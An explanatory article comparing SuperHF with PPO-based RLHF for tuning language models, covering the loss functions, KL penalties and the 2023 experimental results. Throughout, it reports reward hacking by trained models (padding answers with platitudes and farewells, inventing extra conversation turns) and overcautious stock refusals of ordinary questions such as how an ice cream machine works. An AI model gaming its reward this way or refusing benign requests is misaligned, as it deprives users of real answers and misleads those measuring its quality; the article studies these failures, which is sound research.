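# SuperHF: supervised iterative learning from human feedback as an alternative to PPO

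## Training language models on human preferences with PPO

SuperHF (Supervised Iterative Learning from Human Feedback) is a method for tuning a language model to human preferences. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT. Both methods start from a model that already writes fluent text, and both rely on a scoring model trained on human judgements. To update the language model using these scores, RLHF at that time used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), while SuperHF uses ordinary supervised training.

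A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. Training on web text makes a model good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with a question about the capital of Germany.

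### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

The widely accepted remedy in early 2023 was OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens in the example answer, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. The loss is differentiable with respect to the model's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can lower it.

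SFT has two drawbacks. Good written answers are expensive, and imitating them doesn't require anyone to specify what makes an answer good. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) contrast SFT with attempts to infer the objective behind the behaviour. Choosing the better of two answers is usually cheaper than writing one, and a reward model can be trained on such choices.

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number R(x) for a text x instead of token probabilities. For a pair in which a person preferred a to b, the training loss is

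−log σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers a to b. If the model gives a score of 2 to a, the preferred answer, and 1 to b, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Gradient descent therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the difference.

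The reward model is useful because it can score text no human has read. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that people cannot supply enough feedback before every training update. But the score is a fairly rough substitute for human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had not contributed to their training data with about 70% accuracy.

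The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model generates N completions to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the chance that at least one completion falls in the top tenth of what the model would write for that prompt is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. This method is easy to set up, but every answer requires sixteen completions because the model itself never improves.

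### The RLHF loss and how PPO lowers it

RLHF changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely in the first place. Write p0 for the model before preference tuning (the prior) and pθ for the model in training, with weights θ. The loss is

L(θ) = −E[R(x)] + β KL(pθ||p0),

where E denotes the average over completions x that pθ writes. Minimizing −E[R(x)] raises the average score. The other term is a penalty for drifting from the prior, with a coefficient β that sets how much extra reward a given amount of drift must bring.

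KL(pθ||p0), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(pθ(x)/p0(x)) over the trained model's own completions. It is zero when the distributions match, but otherwise its value can depend heavily on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the prior splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model always gives one of them. Then KL(pθ||p0) is log 2, about 0.69, while KL(p0||pθ) is infinite, because the prior gives half its probability to an answer the trained model never gives. RLHF uses KL(pθ||p0), which only lightly penalizes the trained model for dropping some of the prior's answers, while SuperHF uses KL(p0||pθ).

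This loss is harder to lower than the SFT loss because the reward model scores finished text, which the language model produces by randomly sampling tokens. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different word. The text can't change by a correspondingly small amount, so the usual backpropagation of gradients doesn't work through the sampling step.

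Mukobi and colleagues call the loss non-differentiable for this reason. Strictly, the average reward does have a gradient, and what fails is the attempt to compute it by passing derivatives back through a sample. Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, get it another way. Since the gradient of pθ(x) equals pθ(x) times the gradient of log pθ(x),

∇E[R(x)] = E[R(x) ∇log pθ(x)].

R(x) appears on the right-hand side only as a number, so we do not need to differentiate it. The method samples completions, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make each completion more probable in proportion to its score.

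This raw estimate is very noisy. If two completions score 5 and 6, the update pushes up the probability of both, and the useful information is in the small difference between the two pushes. PPO therefore trains another model, the critic, to predict the expected reward from each point in the text. The advantage, A, is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, and a token with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

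PPO also limits the size of each update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling. One round of training thus consists of sampling completions, scoring them, computing advantages, updating the language model and updating the critic, after which the sampling starts afresh.

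All this takes a lot of memory. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, count at least four models in the standard setup:

- the language model in training, which they call the actor;
- the reference, a frozen copy of the starting model, for the KL penalty;
- the critic, also in training;
- the frozen reward model.

They put PPO's total memory use at more than three times that of SFT, and estimated that full training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would need 220 GB, on processors with 80 GB each. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives 280 GB, using a different accounting. Most of the memory goes to the actor and the critic, because a model in training needs room for gradients and optimizer data as well as weights.

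PPO is no longer the default. Lambert describes the spread of methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which replaces the critic with the average score of several completions to the same prompt. Many recent training runs for reasoning drop the KL penalty. But in 2023, an open-source group that wanted to do RLHF generally had to get PPO working.

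### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Any method that heavily optimizes an imperfect score risks reward hacking, where the reward model gives high scores to answers that people would judge poor. If labelers tended to choose courteous answers, for example, courtesy would raise R. Asked for the boiling point of water, a heavily optimized model might then write three sentences of thanks and good wishes without giving a temperature. With mode collapse, a sharp loss of variety, the model would give those same three sentences in response to questions about cooking, tax and poetry.

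Mukobi and colleagues saw some of their models append irrelevant platitudes to every completion, apologize while refusing to answer, or claim to work in technical support at a large company. Santacroce and colleagues found that PPO-trained models often learned to repeat their answers to questions from a Stack Exchange dataset.

Mukobi and colleagues treat mode collapse as a symptom of reward hacking. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that it has a separate cause, and a simple calculation supports them. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), the loss is minus the average score. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which score 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1. Any probability left on A or B lowers the average below 2.1, so the best possible model answers C every time, although B is nearly as good. This holds even if the reward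 model captures human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would fix the empty courtesies but not the mode collapse.

### The Bayesian reading

The KL penalty prevents the collapse, and Korbak and colleagues explain what it puts in its place. Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it by the weight of the evidence and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Treat the untuned model p0 as the prior and exp(R(x)/β) as the evidence that x is a good answer. The updated distribution is

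p*(x) = p0(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p0(x) exp(R(x)/β) over all possible texts. Minimizing the RLHF loss turns out to be the same as bringing pθ as close as possible to this target. The proof takes two lines, with every average over completions from pθ:

KL(pθ||p*) = E[log pθ(x) − log p0(x) − R(x)/β + log Z]

= KL(pθ||p0) − E[R(x)]/β + log Z = L(θ)/β + log Z.

Neither β nor Z depends on θ, so the weights that minimize one side also minimize the other. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p* is the best possible outcome of RLHF. Korbak and colleagues prove the result for β = 1 and rewards that are always negative, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) keeps β in the derivation. Mukobi and colleagues write that the loss is proportional to the divergence. This overlooks the constant log Z, but their argument still holds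 because the gradient of a constant is zero.

The three answers from before show what β does. Suppose the prior gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

| Answer | Score | Prior | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 | Target, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| C | 2.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the target shifts towards the better answers but still includes every answer. At β = 0.1, only the weak answer disappears. At β = 0.01, a score lead of 0.1 is enough to eliminate B, and the target collapses again.

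Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it. Reinforcement learning is then one of several methods, and filtering a model's samples is another. SFT also minimizes a KL divergence, but with the example answers as the target and the two distributions in reverse order. They point out that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty degenerates, while at least one method that minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning, Generative Distributional Control, gets results comparable to RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it brings the model close to a good target, not because it maximizes reward.

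The algebra does not fully support that conclusion. The identity describes the minimum of the loss, not how close any algorithm gets to it. It also does not correct flaws in the reward model, so if empty courtesies score well, p* makes them more likely too. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. Some evidence also suggests that the penalty does less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that, at the same distance from the prior, an explicit KL penalty increased the proxy reward but not the true reward.

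PPO is only one way of approaching the target, and a simpler method might also work. In the InstructGPT experiments, labelers preferred the PPO models to the SFT models, and preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the step from SFT to PPO added a reward model and reinforcement learning together, so the results could not show which was responsible for the improvement. Mukobi and colleagues suspected the reward model, because it extends human judgements to answers that no labeler has seen, and thought PPO might be an unnecessary source of instability. To test this, they trained models using a reward model without reinforcement learning.

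## How SuperHF works, from class project to published method

SuperHF began in early 2023 as a project for CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing. Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford (2023) described the first version in *SuperHF: Supervised Finetuning from Human Feedback*. That version raised the reward but made the model worse on every alignment test they ran, which helps explain why the published method has a penalty that the class project lacked.

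### The class project

The students started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that already followed instructions, and scored its answers with an existing reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Their general plan was to generate answers to a large batch of prompts, which they called a superbatch, and fine-tune on the K highest-scoring answers. In practice, they filled each superbatch with copies of a single prompt and kept only the best answer. Many of their prompts were meant to provoke harmful replies, and even decent answers to those tended to score low, so selecting answers across different prompts would have favored easy questions. The best run went through 2,000 superbatches, and its listed settings include no KL penalty.

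The average reward rose steadily, and the students thought the answers improved for a while, but the model also learned to pad them. When asked how tourists pay for things in countries with other currencies, the final model gave one vague sentence of advice and then "Thank you!! Have a great day too :) bye for now!", followed by more good wishes until it reached the length limit.

The reward model did not penalize this. Asked what would make a friend's fridge stink, the final SuperHF model advised against using harmful substances at home and added the same farewell. Its response scored 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a sensible refusal by one of the students and ChatGPT's refusal each scored 0.361.

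Tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness went the other way from the reward:

| Model | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned start | 0.627 | 0.770 | 0.638 |
| After SuperHF | 0.559 | 0.705 | 0.534 |
| After RLHF | 0.576 | 0.754 | 0.655 |

The students wrote that RLHF improved all three scores, but by their figures, only harmlessness improved over the instruction-tuned starting model. RLHF was also a weak baseline. In nine short runs, its reward stayed flat or fell, and the model often ended up repeating a single word. The students suspected that SuperHF had overfitted to a small reward model and hoped that a stronger one would help.

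### The published training loop

The October 2023 version, which Mukobi and colleagues also presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a reward model of the team's own. It also added the KL penalty. With the default settings, Mukobi and colleagues ran this loop:

1. Take the next prompt and put it after a sentence that introduces a helpful and harmless AI assistant.
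2. Sample 16 completions of up to 64 tokens from the current model, leaving out the least likely tokens at each position.
3. Cut off each completion where the model starts to write further turns of the conversation.
4. Score the completions with the reward model and keep the best one.
5. Take one gradient step on the SuperHF loss, using that completion.
6. Go back to the first step with the updated model.

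The third step makes this cut because the models tended to continue the conversation on their own, writing repeated exchanges of thanks between an imaginary user and the assistant. Mukobi and colleagues found that these extra turns were full of reward hacking.

A default run covers 2,048 prompts, with one gradient step per prompt. For each prompt, the model generates 16 completions (32,768 in total) and trains on one. The model generates each superbatch after the previous step has updated it, so the training data change as the model does.

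The team trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) and left LLaMA's own weights frozen. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. At the team's chosen rank of 4, adapting a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns means training 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They adapted two matrices in each of LLaMA's 32 layers, for a total of about 2.1 million trained numbers. One of the adapters that Mukobi uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *shf-v4-llama-s4-10k-kl-0.2 / adapter_model.bin*, is 8.43 MB, consistent with 2.1 million numbers at four bytes each.

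Adapters reduce the memory needed for the KL penalty, because switching them off recovers the prior exactly, without a second copy of the model. The team also trained its PPO baseline with adapters, so this benefit isn't specific to SuperHF. SuperHF itself removes PPO's critic, advantages and clipping.

### The loss

The loss for each step is

L(θ) = KL(p̃||pθ) + β KL(p0||pθ),

where p̃ is the distribution of the completions that survived the filter, and β is 0.23 by default. With a single survivor x*, p̃ gives probability 1 to x* and 0 to everything else. Only one term of the average remains:

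KL(p̃||pθ) = 1 · log(1/pθ(x*)) = −log pθ(x*).

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this term is the sum of −log p over the tokens of x*. It is the cross-entropy loss used in SFT, except that the model wrote the answer instead of a contractor. Mukobi and colleagues note that expert iteration uses the same term without the penalty.

The reward is used to pick x* but does not appear in the loss. Since x* is then fixed text, ordinary backpropagation applies. Once x* is chosen, the size of its reward does not affect the update. A completion that beats the runner-up by 0.1 produces the same update as one that beats it by 5. If all sixteen completions are bad, the model still trains on the least bad one, whereas PPO could make all of them less likely.

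### A penalty in the opposite order

SuperHF's penalty, KL(p0||pθ), reverses the order used in RLHF and so increases more when a model drops some of the prior's answers. Suppose the prior gives an answer a probability of 10%. If the trained model gives it 1%, that answer adds 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, to the divergence. If the model gives it 0.01%, the answer adds 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, uses the same property to keep a model from dropping any of the outputs in its target.

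Later experiments suggest that the order matters in practice. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared the two penalties in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models trained with RLHF's order settled on a single style of solution, while those trained with SuperHF's order kept several. The evidence is indirect, because those models were trained to maximize a reward and not, as in SuperHF, to imitate filtered samples.

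The reversed penalty is much weaker against new behavior. Suppose a model puts 81% of its probability on one answer the prior would give once in a million tries, and divides the remaining 19% among the prior's usual answers in their old proportions. KL(p0||pθ) is then only about 1.7, because each usual answer is about five times less likely than before. KL(pθ||p0) is about 10.7, because most of what the model now writes is very unlikely under the prior. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) treats this freedom as an advantage, since it lets a model find solutions that its starting point would never have produced. With a flawed reward model, it also allows hacked answers. A farewell in four out of five answers would add little to SuperHF's penalty, as long as the plain answers remained possible.

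### What the loss aims at

Korbak and colleagues showed that RLHF aims at a Bayesian target, the prior multiplied by exp(R(x)/β) and rescaled. Mukobi and colleagues present p̃ as a practical stand-in for that target and say that adding the penalty "could be interpreted as a heuristic Bayesian update". To see how close the resemblance is, hold p̃ fixed and write out both divergences:

L(θ) = constant − Σ [p̃(x) + β p0(x)] log pθ(x).

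The constant collects the terms without θ. The weights in square brackets sum to 1 + β, so dividing by that gives a proper distribution,

m(x) = (p̃(x) + β p0(x)) / (1 + β).

The loss then equals (1 + β) KL(m||pθ) plus another constant, so it is smallest when pθ = m. At β = 0.23, m is a blend of 81% filtered samples and 19% prior.

So the minimum is a weighted average, where Bayes' rule would give a product. A product can nearly eliminate an answer that the evidence counts against, but with an average every answer keeps at least β/(1 + β), or 0.187, of its prior probability, however badly it scores. "Heuristic" is a fair word for this, and it describes the method better than the rest of the phrase does.

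To illustrate the difference, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, the superbatch contains four completions. A is selected only if all four completions are A, which has a probability of 0.6^4, or 0.130. C is selected if at least one completion is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^4, or 0.344. B has the remaining probability. Each superbatch yields only one selected completion, but averaged over many superbatches, p̃ is this best-of-4 distribution, and the derivation above still holds.

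| Distribution | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Best-of-4 from the prior | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 |
| SuperHF minimum, round 1, β = 0.23 | 0.218 | 0.484 | 0.298 |
| Round 2 without the penalty | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| Round 2 with the penalty | 0.114 | 0.251 | 0.635 |
| Many rounds with the penalty | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.831 |
| RLHF target, β = 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |

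A round means sampling from the current model, filtering the samples, and training until the loss reaches its minimum. Without the penalty, a model that has matched the best-of-4 distribution generates the next superbatch, so the next round filters an already filtered distribution. After two rounds, C has a probability of 0.815 and A's is close to zero. The penalty slows this shift and eventually stops it, because each round mixes the original prior back in.

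But it mixes the prior back in regardless of answer quality. After many rounds, A is still twice as likely as B, even though B is the better answer. This is because A started out twice as likely and both have fallen to their minimum probabilities. An RLHF target with β at about 0.36 would give C the same 0.831 but leave A with 0.018 and B with 0.151. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which a divergence in this order preserves variety but often leaves noticeable probability on low-reward answers.

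The example also shows why the β of SuperHF and the β of RLHF can't be compared directly. If every reward were multiplied by ten, SuperHF's rows would not change, because the filter uses only the ranking, but the RLHF target at β = 1 would give C more than 99.9%. So a coefficient of 0.23 in one method can't be called stricter or looser than 0.2 in the other.

### From the formula to actual training

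Real training doesn't reach these minima. SuperHF takes one small step on each prompt before moving to the next, so most of what the model learns about a question comes from training on other questions. The loss pushes toward the floor of 0.187, but a run of 2,048 steps may end far above or below it.

The divergence KL(p0||pθ) over complete texts equals the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over texts sampled from the prior. But the SuperHF loop samples only from the model in training. Mukobi and colleagues say that their loss operates on tokens, but they don't specify which text the penalty uses. The obvious choice is the winning completion, which can be run through the model with the adapters on and off to compare the next-token probabilities at each position.

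On that reading, the penalty covers less than the formula does. If the winning answer starts with "Sorry", the penalty discourages the model from dropping other opening words, but it doesn't measure how the model would continue after them. The model could stop producing the second half of an answer that starts with "Paris" without increasing the loss. The table's guarantee for whole answers therefore may not hold for the trained model, and experiments have to test whether its answers stay varied.

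### Tests of the design

Mukobi and colleagues varied the size of the superbatch to see how selective the filter should be. With a superbatch of one, the reward model has no effect because there is only one completion to choose. Two completions did considerably better than one, and the gains leveled off after about 16. Simple statistics predict this pattern, since the best of N random completions beats, on average, a fraction N/(N + 1) of what the model would write. Going from one to two raises that fraction from 50% to 67%, while going from 16 to 32 raises it only from 94% to 97% and doubles the amount of sampling.

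They also tested whether the model needs updating between prompts. By default, it updates after every prompt. At the other extreme, it answers all the prompts first, the reward model filters the answers into one dataset, and fine-tuning happens once at the end. The average training score tended to fall as more prompts accumulated before each update, which the team took as justification for the iterative design. This measure may exaggerate the effect. If the score averages the completions sampled during training, a single-pass run draws all of them from the untuned model, so its score can't reflect any improvement from fine-tuning. Comparing the finished models on new prompts would be a better test.

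The last of these tests extended training to 8,192 steps, four times the default. The training reward rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps and had not leveled off by the end. Each doubling of the steps therefore added about the same reward but required twice as many completions as the previous doubling. Steps 1,025 to 2,048 required 16,384 completions, and steps 4,097 to 8,192 required 65,536. The class project's reward had also risen steadily while its model was learning to say goodbye, so the rise here suggests that training was stable but not necessarily that the completions improved.

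## What the 2023 experiments found

### Models, prompts and reward models

Mukobi and colleagues ran PPO and SuperHF from the same starting models and scored the results on 1,000 prompts that they had kept out of training. All the models had about 7 billion parameters and descended from LLaMA. The main comparisons use three starting points:

- LLaMA itself, with no further training;
- FeedME, which the team made by fine-tuning LLaMA on the preferred answers from 49,516 comparison pairs;
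- Instruct, which the team made by fine-tuning LLaMA on 12,379 demonstrations of following instructions.

Several appendix tables cover a separate set of models, whose results are not interchangeable with those from the other set. These models started from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that other Stanford researchers had fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5.

The prompts came in equal shares from five sources. Three were Anthropic collections: requests for help, requests likely to draw harmful answers, and attempts to provoke a model. The other two were Self-Instruct, a set of model-written instructions, and web questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project.

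The team split its human comparisons in half and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on each half. One scored completions during training, and the other scored the finished models. Each reward model matched the human choice about 67% of the time on the half it was not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mukobi and colleagues used the second reward model to test whether the gains would carry over to a scorer the language model had not trained against. But both reward models were built from the same pretrained network, GPT-Neo, and the researchers found that they tended to score the same completion similarly. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) warns that reward models with the same pretraining data are too similar for one to reveal all of the other's errors, so this check may understate reward hacking. For example, a cheerful farewell that inflates the first model's score probably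 inflates the second's too.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a stronger check in earlier work at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As a language model optimized a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. SuperHF's test scores could miss such a fall.

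### Stability across settings and seeds

Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF with PPO during their hyperparameter sweeps, which they count as 100 runs. The loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs, and the reward rose over training in only 15.0% of them. The loss never exploded in the SuperHF runs, and the reward rose in 85.4% of them.

These percentages depend on the settings in the sweeps, and the paper does not give the ranges. A sweep with many high learning rates will produce many failures. The number of runs per method is also unclear, though it can't have been 50 or 100 for SuperHF, since 85.4% of either is not a whole number.

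With the best settings fixed, the difference in stability between SuperHF and PPO largely disappeared. When the team ran each method with 20 random seeds, both raised the reward, and their confidence intervals were about equally wide. PPO's instability therefore came mostly from the choice of settings, so a group that already had good ones would have less reason to switch to SuperHF.

Finding PPO settings that worked took the team many months and hundreds of runs. They started with TRL, an open-source library, and settings that had worked for a LLaMA model answering Stack Exchange questions, but these did not transfer well. They eventually cut the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.000005 and the batch size from 128 to 16, and held the KL coefficient at 0.2 instead of letting it fall to 0.1. Rescaling the rewards also helped, but several other adjustments made no noticeable difference. SuperHF,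 by contrast, worked quite well from the first implementation.

The small batch may have contributed to the trouble. PPO averages its gradient over the completions in a batch, so cutting the batch from 128 to 16 makes the estimate roughly 2.8 times as noisy, other things being equal. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes stable PPO training on models of the same size with 128 samples per batch. But the SuperHF team tuned the batch size, so the larger batch may have failed in their setup for some other reason.

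### Reward, and the strength of the PPO baseline

On the held-out prompts, SuperHF improved on plain LLaMA's reward, but PPO did not. Both methods gained only a little when they started from FeedME and much more when they started from Instruct, where SuperHF finished clearly ahead. The two models trained from Instruct also outscored best-of-16 sampling, although they generated only one answer per prompt.

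The appendix breaks down the rewards for the Alpaca set by source, leaving out Self-Instruct:

| Prompts | Alpaca | RLHF | SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 0.07 | −0.46 | 0.45 |
| Requests likely to draw harm | −3.79 | −3.05 | −2.58 |
| Deliberate provocation | −3.38 | −2.88 | −2.49 |
| Web questions | −1.85 | −2.10 | −1.74 |
| All | −2.23 | −2.11 | −1.58 |

If two answers to the same prompt differ in score by 0.53, the overall gap between SuperHF and RLHF, the reward model's formula predicts that a person would choose the higher-scoring one 63% of the time. For RLHF's overall gain of 0.12 over Alpaca, the figure is only 53%. By the reward model's scores, PPO improved the answers to hostile prompts and made the answers to ordinary ones worse. SuperHF's scores rose on all four sources, but also rose most on the hostile prompts.

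A lead over PPO means more if the PPO baseline was strong. Mukobi and colleagues took their best PPO settings and varied only the KL coefficient:

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

An optimizer that works well should reach its highest reward at β = 0, where no KL penalty competes with the reward. SuperHF did, but PPO had its worst result there, close to the −2.73 that untuned LLaMA scored on the test prompts. Mukobi and colleagues attribute PPO's result to unstable training at low KL coefficients.

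*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* partly supports the SuperHF findings. It calls the KL penalty critical to PPO's stability, although a coefficient of 0.05 was enough in its experiments. The reward in the SuperHF baseline failed to rise, but in the plain PPO runs of *Secrets of RLHF* it kept rising while human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement in the answers.

PPO can also work without the penalty. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their reinforcement learning experiments except those that studied the penalty itself. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also used zero in its main experiments, and found that a coefficient as high as 0.5 could make training collapse. The poor result at β = 0 is therefore probably due to this particular PPO setup. The sweep kept every other setting at values chosen for β = 0.2, so a lower learning rate might have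 kept the runs with a weaker penalty from failing. SuperHF beat a PPO baseline that worked only in a narrow range even after months of tuning, so it is unclear how SuperHF would compare with a better one.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

To detect mode collapse, Mukobi and colleagues adapted METEOR, a score that compares the words of a machine translation with those of a reference translation. They sampled pairs of completions from the same prompt source, usually 16 or 32 pairs per source, scored each pair with METEOR, and averaged the scores. This average, which they call METEOR similarity, is high when a model gives the same answer to every question.

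This measures repetition, which is only one sign of reward hacking. It would miss flattery worded differently each time and answers that are varied but false. It would also count against a model that properly refuses two dangerous requests in similar language.

The clearest result comes from two SuperHF runs that started from LLaMA and differed only in the penalty weight β. With β = 0, the model reached the highest reward, but its completions became very similar to one another. With β = 0.35, the reward leveled off slightly lower, and the completions stayed about as similar to one another as those of untuned LLaMA.

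When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the unpenalized model generated a message that the conversation could not continue because "The content that you've shared violates our community standards," followed by repeated hopes for content that everyone could enjoy. The team found this answer, or a close variant, in response to nearly every deliberately provocative prompt, where a stock refusal is often reasonable, but also in response to some ordinary ones.

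The team then tried penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, starting from both LLaMA and Instruct. Starting from Instruct gave a wider range of coefficients that combined high reward with low similarity. GPT-4 also rated answer quality higher across a broad middle range of coefficients than at the extremes, though the error bars on the average ratings were wide.

These experiments show that the penalty protects SuperHF from one kind of collapse. They don't show that SuperHF hacks the reward less than PPO does, because the METEOR comparisons cover only SuperHF runs. For a direct comparison, the appendix has GPT-4's ratings of the Alpaca set, on a scale where higher is always better:

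| Quality rated | Alpaca | RLHF | SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from reward gaming | 7.23 | 7.03 | 7.27 |
| Answering directly | 6.65 | 6.21 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.38 | 7.05 | 7.54 |
| Freedom from bias | 9.00 | 9.09 | 9.41 |

SuperHF leads RLHF by 0.24 points on reward gaming, but individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2. The standard error of the difference would be 0.28 with 100 ratings per model, which is larger than the difference, and 0.09 with 1,000. Mukobi and colleagues don't give the number of ratings, so the lead is hard to judge. Their question to GPT-4 was also narrow, since it defined reward hacking as unnecessary niceties and platitudes.

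GPT-4 rated Alpaca as more evasive after either RLHF or SuperHF training. In one randomly chosen example, a user asked how celebrities who smoked cannabis had avoided possession charges while it was illegal. The RLHF model thanked the user for the information and offered further help. The SuperHF model declined to give legal advice. The original Alpaca attempted an explanation, which may not be better than giving no answer if the explanation was made up.

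### Calibration and benchmarks

Preference tuning can damage abilities that the reward model never measures. One such ability is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70% probability to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be right.

Mukobi and colleagues tested how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They sorted the probabilities for options A to D into ten bands and compared each band with the share of answers that were correct. The mean squared error was 0.0081 for Instruct, 0.0102 after RLHF and 0.0050 after SuperHF. The square roots give typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 9, 10 and 7 percentage points. When training started from plain LLaMA, both methods reduced the error by about the same amount, from 0.0212 to 0.0162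 with RLHF and 0.0158 with SuperHF.

The team suggests that SuperHF's cross-entropy loss may encourage calibration, but this can only be part of an explanation. Cross-entropy rewards probabilities that match the training data, and SuperHF's filtered completions don't include the right answers to exam questions. The advantage is also clear from only one of the two starting points.

The team found no significant differences among its models, except Alpaca, in average scores for general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and safety. Alpaca scored better, especially on safety. Little change in general knowledge and common-sense reasoning is a good outcome, because SuperHF is meant to change how a model answers without making it less capable. It is also an improvement on the class project, where SuperHF lowered every alignment score.

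The detailed tables for the Alpaca set mostly agree. Average common-sense accuracy was 62.9% for Alpaca, 63.0% for RLHF and 62.9% for SuperHF. The largest gap was on a test of judgements about virtues, where Alpaca scored 0.523, RLHF 0.406 and SuperHF 0.555. RLHF did better than SuperHF on some other ethics tests. Elsewhere in the appendix, Mukobi and colleagues claim a significant improvement on safety benchmarks, but their averages don't support so strong a claim.

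The MMLU table also appears to contain an error, because Alpaca and RLHF have identical scores in all four subject groups but different overall averages, 34.4% and 33.7%. SuperHF's average of 34.5% is therefore not evidence that it outperforms RLHF.

### GPT-4 as the judge

The team had GPT-4, instead of human raters, choose between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. It converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, where a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated side is more likely to win. SuperHF trained from Instruct had the highest rating of the eight models in the main comparison. Ratings fell for the two RLHF models and for SuperHF trained from LLaMA, which the team took as a sign that these models had overoptimized the reward.

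SuperHF won only 45.0% of its head-to-head comparisons with RLHF trained from the same Instruct model. Its top rating came from beating other opponents, including untuned LLaMA (70.0%) and Instruct (65.0%).

These win rates probably rest on very few comparisons. The main text reports 640 pairs of answers, and eight models form 28 match-ups, so each match-up would have about 23 pairs. The percentages fit this estimate, since 45.0% is 9 wins out of 20. If those were the actual counts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 66%, which is too wide to show which model GPT-4 preferred.

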